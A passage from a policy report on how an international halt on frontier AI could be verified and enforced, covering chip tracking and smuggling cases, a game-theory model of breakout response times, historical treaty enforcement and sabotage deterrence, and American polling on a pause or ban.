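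In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found plausible. Meselson's team could not visit the city until the 1990s, when it showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, had defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

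Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol on declarations and visits in 1995. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. The first complaint was reasonable, because a laboratory needs only a small sample to start growing a germ, and equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. But without a protocol, the convention has no better way to catch cheats.

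In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group that has discussed verification again. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree on a set of reforms. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave no details. The convention still has no way of checking compliance. Its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

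### Finding and following the chips

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Each one is a separate object with a serial number, so an inspector's count should match the records exactly. But inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, which is more like monitoring a chemical plant, and what researchers are discovering, which is more like monitoring biological research.

Some checks are ready and others need years of work. Most of the estimates below come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which assumes strong political support. The estimate for catching smugglers comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

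| Check | When it could be ready |
|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Now, if inspectors can enter |
| Whistleblower channels and interviews | Now |
| Register of chips and their owners | Within a year |
| Locating chips remotely | About a year against smugglers, at least two against a government |
| Secure monitoring devices added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to make and fit |
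| Reliable proof of what chips are doing | After years of research |

New chips would be the easiest for inspectors to track, because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this tracking to keep working even if the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because inspectors would already know about every new chip.

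Chips already in use are harder to track. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

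Satellites can find the largest data centres, and electricity records can help, but both become much less reliable as sites get smaller and look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding unregistered chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as algorithms improve. They don't consider legal or commercial obstacles, and their estimate of the size at which satellites stop being reliable rests on a single analysis. Even so, that size is hundreds of times larger than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep unmonitored.

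Scher and colleagues reject the argument that old chips hardly matter because companies will soon have made many times as many new ones. They say the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. That seems right, and better algorithms would make a hidden stock more useful each year. But hidden chips also wear out, and their owners couldn't replace them if inspectors registered every new chip. A careful search when the agreement began would therefore help a lot.

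At a registered site, inspectors can check a random sample of chip serial numbers. Suppose the site lists 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. An inspector who looks for 300 of the listed chips, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 are missing, the chance falls to 39%, and the inspector would have to look for about 1,700 chips to have a 95% chance again. A strict limit therefore takes a lot of work to check, even at a declared site.

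Inspectors could also locate chips from a distance. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, so it isn't in mainland China. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to stop another computer from answering in its place. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious because they assume that a government has the chip and can spend billions of dollars on defeating the check. A method could therefore be good enough for export controls well before it was good enough for a treaty.

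### What the chips are doing

An inspector who knows where a chip is still has to find out whether it is training a new model or serving a finished one. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to tell from the outside by measuring how much power a single Nvidia H200 drew. They made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software separated training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Training was particularly easy to recognise when the algorithm updated the model's parameters.

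This is a good result, but it comes from one chip in a laboratory. At an honest data centre with 100,000 chips, misreading 3% of recordings would produce 3,000 false alarms every five seconds, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone. Scher and Thiergart also expected power readings to be hard to rely on against a government trying to mislead inspectors.

They thought limiting the connections between chips was more promising. During training, chips have to share their adjustments to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that could mean two terabytes at every step, while a page of text written by a finished model takes up a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let groups of about 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The groups could then serve customers but would struggle to train a large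 model together. This needs only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit the site to check that nobody had added faster cables.

A data centre could also list all the work its chips had done, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it and compare the results. The inspectors would need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a way to check the listed work by recording a cluster's network traffic, without either side having to trust the other's processors.

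Until methods like these are reliable, inspectors can partly compensate with more access. They can stay at the site, watch it on camera and, if they are still unsure, have the operator switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this last option is always available at a monitored site. But switching off a data centre that hospitals or banks depend on would be an expensive way to settle a doubt, and governments would be reluctant to do it.

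### People who talk

A large secret project needs staff, and any of them might reveal it. Pasechnik revealed more about the Soviet programme than Western governments had learned in years of watching from outside. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways of finding a secret AI project, and governments could set up reporting channels for them now.

The best model for rewarding whistleblowers may be the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives them 10 to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist who exposes a government project risks much more than a banker, so Scher suggests also offering asylum to the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country oversee the interview to prevent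 misconduct, but some researchers would say less with that official in the room.

These methods work best in countries where people can talk to foreigners and leave. China would probably learn more about a secret American project this way than the United States would learn about a Chinese one, and American negotiators would want something to make up for that. Whistleblowers also tend to come forward late. Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after the Soviet network began, and a secret AI project might need only months.

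### Checking a ban on research

Better algorithms are harder for inspectors to find than chips, because an algorithm may fit on a page. Scher's paper, which MIRI published in June 2026, goes through 28 ways of checking compliance with a ban on frontier AI research, using MIRI's draft treaty as the example. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, don't really verify compliance but would still give other countries some reassurance.

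Researchers leave traces because they have to test their ideas on chips. Ideas that work in a small test often fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a lot of computing power. But many useful discoveries begin with small experiments. About half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments too small for any method Scher knows of to detect reliably.

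Scher's most useful suggestion is to look for the results of secret research where people would want to use them. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for important methods unknown before the ban. Somebody might still find a better algorithm in secret, but would risk exposure by using it at any of the world's large data centres. An AI could do the review and report only violations, so that human inspectors never saw a company's secrets. Both countries would then have to trust that AI and be confident that nobody had fooled it or withheld code.

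Companies that used to build frontier models would face closer monitoring. Auditors could work in their offices full-time, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance, which would mostly prevent accidental violations. Employees from different divisions could sign statements that their company was doing no forbidden work. Scher considers such statements cheap but ineffective against a competent cheat.

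The ban would have some effect even without monitoring, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. That would leave hundreds to thousands of researchers out of tens of thousands. Many of them would be working alone or with little money, so the remaining danger would come mainly from governments.

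AI that can do the research itself would make cheating harder to detect. A secret project would need only chips and a capable model, with no human experts who might defect. Monitoring an AI raises fewer objections than monitoring a person, and companies could scan what their models are working on, as many already do to catch misuse. But they can only do this on registered chips. Scher therefore considers unknown data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, as Koopmanschap and Barten do for limits on chips.

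A government could also abuse search warrants, lie detectors and software that monitors researchers' computers to suppress dissent or stop legitimate science, as Scher acknowledges. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk and are among the most effective methods, so starting with them would weaken a treaty's ability to detect cheating less than its drafters might fear.

### What export controls have caught and missed

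Nobody has tried these methods on an AI treaty, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with discouraging results so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power there. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 16 H100s in MIRI's draft would take two years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If all the smuggled chips could work together as efficiently, they would reach it in about 25 minutes. They belong to many different owners, but a small fraction of them would be enough to reach the limit.

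Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. Known cases of chips leaving legitimate suppliers, adjusted for undiscovered cases, gave a median of about 530,000 chips. Reports about Chinese dealers and how much they sell gave about 700,000. The largest unknown is how much smuggling gets noticed. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80%. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

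Comparing trade records would have raised suspicions. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nuclear inspectors routinely compare what one country says it shipped with what another says it received, but nobody is responsible for doing this with chips.

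A similar gap appeared at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in South-East Asia, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. That hardware contained at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. In nuclear accounting terms, about 50,000 chips were unaccounted for. Some may have been in storage or in transit, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

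In another case earlier in 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. According to the indictment, the men showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already left for China. On 8 December prosecutors added to the case a Chinese electronics executive who they say was working on behalf of Megaspeed (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips to China* (2026)). One of the executive's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work and confirm the identity of whoever is showing them round.

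The American agency responsible for these checks is short of money and uses outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for it in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still be too little. They want exporters and private auditors to do more of the checking, but the government doesn't yet have a system for approving auditors. Much of the smuggling may therefore be due to weak enforcement rather than anything inherent in chips.

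Reselling restricted American chips is legal in China today, and China has no reason to help the United States stop it. If China joined a treaty to halt advanced AI, it would have to outlaw the trade and look for the chips itself. Export controls are therefore a poor guide to how a treaty would work if China intended to comply, though they are a fairly good guide to what American inspectors would face if China did not.

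Chips made in China never pass through the suppliers that Washington can control. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. American limits on chipmaking machines make large-scale production expensive in China, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. China is also short of the memory that AI chips need, but its output will probably grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. Records from Taiwan will then cover a smaller share of China's chips, and inspectors would have to work inside Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory whose chips inspectors cannot track.

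## Answering a violation in time

Catching a country that cheats achieves little if nobody can respond before it gains an advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites a 1989 American assessment of START verification that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and taking countermeasures in time. Building enough hidden missiles to change the nuclear balance would have taken years, while an AI breakout might take months. In Gan's model, that time shrinks the longer a halt lasts.

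### Why the response window shrinks

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns or copies from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower catches up. Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If nothing else changes,

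catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. That is twice what MIRI expects an American pause to gain. Nobody has measured diffusion's share, though. Gan inferred the four-fifths figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take about a year.

Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months. They stop improving their AI systems but keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that breaks the agreement later has the same gap to close but more chips to close it with. In the model, its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.74 after two. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

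A detection deadline for inspectors can therefore become too long during the pause. Suppose they promise to detect any breakout within a year. If the follower breaks out at month 12, they could find it ten months later and keep their promise, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

### What monitoring is worth

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and nobody responds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a strict prisoner's dilemma, so both race although each would prefer that both pause.

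Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitoring would reveal a breakout, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of a discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and the other country then restarts, which leaves both racing. Keeping the agreement pays if

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

or m ≥ 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore takes more monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this critical window at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the agreement was worth.

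| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |
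| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |

(With cheaper monitoring, the model stops at month 31.8 because too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed.)

Matching safety research makes the pause safer, which gives each country more to lose by ending it. Agreement is harder when neither country is ahead, because a secret advance immediately puts the cheat in front. The time available to respond then depends on how long a lead the cheat needs to win. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

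The baseline probably makes an agreement with China look better than it would be. It assumes the follower's research capacity is worth only 1.7% of the leader's compute, while the estimate of an elevenfold American advantage implies about 9%. In Gan's closest case, at roughly 7%, cooperation ends at month 8.

Even while cooperation holds, the monitoring is weak. At the start it has only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, which is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes. But about two-thirds of the attempts that did happen would succeed, which is far too many if a single violation could produce a superintelligence. Cutting that share to 5% would take a detection rate of ln(20)/12, or 0.25 discoveries a month, four and a half times what the countries would pay for.

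The leader's threat to restart also has to be credible. In Gan's baseline, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and the leader still prefers racing to being overtaken. At the 80% risk from the simulated race, the leader would rather be overtaken than race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 28% risk, the countries gain so little by pausing that cooperation ends almost immediately.

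Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and assumed that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though a leader that waited out all 36 months in the simulation would still reach the most advanced level first. The specific dates are therefore no guide for negotiators. But the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would still have to deal with the growing stock of chips.

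The most direct remedy is to stop adding chips, which in the model would keep the catch-up time from falling. Scher and colleagues also considered shutting down the chips and the factories, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They decided against it because people benefit from existing AI.

### A trade ban that brought countries in

Restarting a race is a poor punishment if everybody fears the race, so an agreement needs other ways to respond. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions. Members could not buy the chemicals from non-members or, after a few years, sell to them. They also stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each new member made staying out more expensive. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

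Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals. The economist Scott Barrett argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply. The trade ban's separate effect is hard to determine because companies were also developing substitutes.

The treaty had a serious violation too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could survive a delay of several years, but under Gan's assumptions an AI agreement could not.

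Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders, though this would put less pressure on China as its own production grew. The makers of ozone-destroying chemicals could switch to selling other products, but a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance may accept no substitute.

### Sanctions on North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017. The Council responded by banning its main exports, including coal and textiles, and capping its oil imports. Trade collapsed, but North Korea kept its weapons, and outside experts estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. It has made up some of the lost income by stealing cryptocurrency.

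Sanctions depend on other countries continuing to apply them. In 2024 Russia, which had voted for the earlier measures against North Korea, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them. The first measures also came after North Korea already had a bomb, which made attacking it much more dangerous. The comparable moment for AI would be after somebody had trained the forbidden model, when economic pressure would be too slow to matter.

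### Sanctions, a deal and bombs in Iran

Iran's opponents tried more methods, and started before it had a nuclear weapon. The UN imposed sanctions from 2006. Around 2010, the Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly an American and Israeli project, wrecked many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them. Tougher sanctions then cut its oil exports by more than half and helped persuade it to negotiate.

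The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave other countries more time to respond to a violation. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its centrifuges, which lengthened the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Critics objected that important limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

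In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, except for a new one at Isfahan that nobody outside Iran had inspected. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

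The agency also cannot establish how much of the uranium remains or where it is. Its last estimate, 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, dates from the day of the first strikes, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities.

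Inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before November's IAEA board meeting. Iran cited security concerns and an American reward for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reports that on 7 December the head of Iran's nuclear programme said no inspectors were in the country and its leader had not authorised talks. PressTV is Iranian state media, but its account of access agrees with the agency's.

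The strikes probably set Iran's enrichment back, but inspectors lost most of their knowledge of the programme. The nuclear deal had given other countries a year's warning and allowed inspections, and it ended because of a political decision in Washington. Bombing a data centre would involve a similar but worse trade-off. It would destroy expensive chips, but copies of a model could survive elsewhere, and the people who built it would still know how.

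### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of such attacks instead of a pause agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the technology, so they will disable the project before it succeeds. It also argues that if every country expects this, none will try to build superintelligence.

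Their escalation ladder starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, and then open cyberattacks on cooling or power. The last two steps are missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

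Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They expect countries to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. They want countries to use that threat to demand inspections, so their plan could support an agreement as well as replace one. They also want data centres far from cities and a clear understanding of which action would bring which response.

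Escalation is the obvious danger. The countries whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States have bombed, including Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China now has hundreds of warheads. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two governments could therefore each believe they would win a confrontation.

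Better computer security could make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also argues that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

Nobody has settled what would justify an attack, either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to be at risk if any rival thinks it unacceptably dangerous, so the most nervous government would set the threshold. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines on automated AI research would work. One said that a more concrete line becomes "more decoupled" from the danger it is meant to prevent. But if the line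 is vague, a rival might attack a project that its owners thought was allowed.

A further problem with covert sabotage is that a country that doesn't know it has been attacked won't be deterred by the attack. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which supporters of sabotage see as an advantage because it hides an attack. But a country whose training run fails by accident might also blame a rival.

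### MIRI's enforcement ladder

Scher and colleagues put many of the same tools in a proposed treaty, which at least gives members a shared limit. A country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the accused country must open the site within 24 hours. After finding a violation, the council can demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.

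As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of work towards superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Countries outside the treaty could also be targets. The member taking action would have to publish its reasons, limit the damage to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

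Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the council, so either founding member could block a search of its own territory. A member could then act alone on its own intelligence. The draft would in effect ask China to promise not to retaliate if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre it suspected of a violation. Neither government seems likely to rely on that promise in a crisis. The draft also bases early strikes on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter refers to a country that has suffered an armed attack, and governments have long disagreed about how far that right covers threats that have not yet materialised.

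A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chips. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger options that their draft does not require. Each superpower could hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's large chip clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Either method could stop a breakout much faster than sanctions and with less risk of war than missiles. But it would also give a rival leverage over a country's economy, and nobody has yet built such controls securely enough for two hostile governments to trust.

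### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

The best broad evidence on enforcement comes from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their members intended. They found no measurable benefit in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security. They also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty (complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement), and only enforcement showed any potential to improve results.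 This counts against the view that inspections alone would hold an AI agreement together.

The finding is weaker than it sounds, because countries may agree to penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. A treaty with penalties could then look effective even if the penalties made no difference. The timing of the effects also suggests that more than punishment is involved. They were much smaller when measured from ratification than from earlier stages, and disappeared when measured from the date a treaty came into force. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that treaties mostly work by changing what governments consider normal, which can happen before any penalty applies.

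Security treaties are also especially hard to judge this way. Researchers can compare trade before and after an agreement, but they cannot observe the wars or weapons programmes that a treaty prevented. The study covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes SALT, START and the other Soviet–American arms limits. It would also exclude an AI agreement that began with only the United States and China. Its examples of enforcement include financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, which are low on MIRI's ladder. It offers no evidence that countries would keep an agreement because they feared sabotage or air strikes.

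## What the public thinks of a pause or a ban

Governments would struggle to sustain a halt on AI if voters opposed it. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want stronger rules, but the share who support a halt ranges from under a third to nearly two-thirds, depending on the poll question.

### From worry to a halt

People who quote these polls often conflate the opinions that AI is worrying, that it is moving too fast, that governments should regulate it, and that its development should stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, helps to separate them. In that survey, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed. Given four options for what American AI companies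 should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. At most about two-fifths of those concerned about human survival therefore chose to stop.

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The center is a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, and the poll's margin of error was 2.9 points. Thinking that AI is developing too quickly doesn't imply support for a particular remedy. A CBS News poll published the same month found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, but its headline result was that they wanted to slow development without stopping it (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

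The Future of Life Institute found far more support for a halt when it surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that split and discloses that the institute is a donor to its publisher.

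The institute wants a ban, and it released the results alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. That is a reason for caution, but the question format probably explains more of the difference. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between stopping and slowing down. The institute's respondents could support several policies, and nearly three-quarters of them also supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third must have supported both policies. Many people who say yes to a pause might therefore settle for a slowdown. A majority also expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway.

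### How the question changes the answer

Polls from 2023 already disagreed widely about slowing AI down. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected several of them. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more caution, got one of the highest figures, which *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites. Later polls vary as much:

| Poll | Choice offered | More caution | More speed | Who ran or commissioned it |
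|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2023 | Slow down, accelerate or keep the same pace | 33% | 11% | Policy research company |
| Data for Progress, 2023 | A message for slowing down or one against it | 56% | 35% | Left-leaning think tank |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow down or speed up | 72% | 8% | Campaign for caution |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down for safety or speed up for a better life | 47% | 24% | Polling company |
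| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules or develop as fast as possible | 80% | 9% | Think tank focused on competition with China |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Support or oppose safety standards that may slow AI | 86% | 9% | University |

A poll's sponsor doesn't reliably predict its result. Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to help the United States stay ahead of China. Even so, four-fifths of respondents preferred keeping the safety rules.

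Offering a middle option changes poll results a lot. In the Public First poll, 39% chose to continue at about the same pace, more than chose either alternative. Mentioning AI's benefits may also reduce support for slowing down. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) told respondents that faster development could improve their lives and make their economies richer, then described the safety case for slowing down. In that poll, 29% took neither side. But when the AI Policy Institute added more detail to its question, support for slowing down stayed at 72%, while support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%.

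*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys to see how much the way a question is asked affects the attitudes to AI that people report. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle option, only 9% gave a positive answer. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so that finding is much more reliable than any one percentage.

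Questions about extinction vary even more. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, *will* end the human race. In a poll described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% called human extinction from AI likely. Someone who thinks the risk is small could sensibly say yes to the first question and no to the other two.

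Most voters do not choose racing even when a poll question mentions China. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether the United States should build powerful AI as fast as possible to beat China, or use its lead to stop any country from building it. TIME reported that 23% chose to race and 50% chose to restrict everyone. However, the second option assumes that the United States could restrain China, which makes it much more attractive than stopping alone. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim of government, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Those respondents did not have to choose between the two aims.

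People care about jobs about as much as human control. The same share, around 80%, wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. One truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. A pause on training frontier models would do little for him, because haulage companies could keep installing existing technology. Some of the public's support for slowing AI is support for slowing its use at work, which few of the proposed halts would do.

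Expected medical benefits are a reason to oppose a pause. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in April 2025 that Americans expected AI to help medical advances. By March 2026 they were divided about its effect on health care, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). None of the questions quoted here offers a choice between waiting for safer AI and getting cures earlier, which is the choice in Bostrom's argument against long delays, or mentions possible stock market losses. "Even if it slows down AI development" is a very small drawback to respondents who already think AI is moving too fast.

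Few people have thought about compute limits or treaties before a pollster asks about them, and some will agree with anything that sounds careful. Some answers are also noise. AI Impacts found 2023 surveys in which 6% to 22% of people agreed that AI was already smarter than humans. Polls can still establish that voters dislike the idea of speeding up AI development, because that result holds under nearly every wording. They are much weaker evidence of how people would vote on a specific ban after a campaign in which opponents had described its drawbacks.

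### What has changed since 2023

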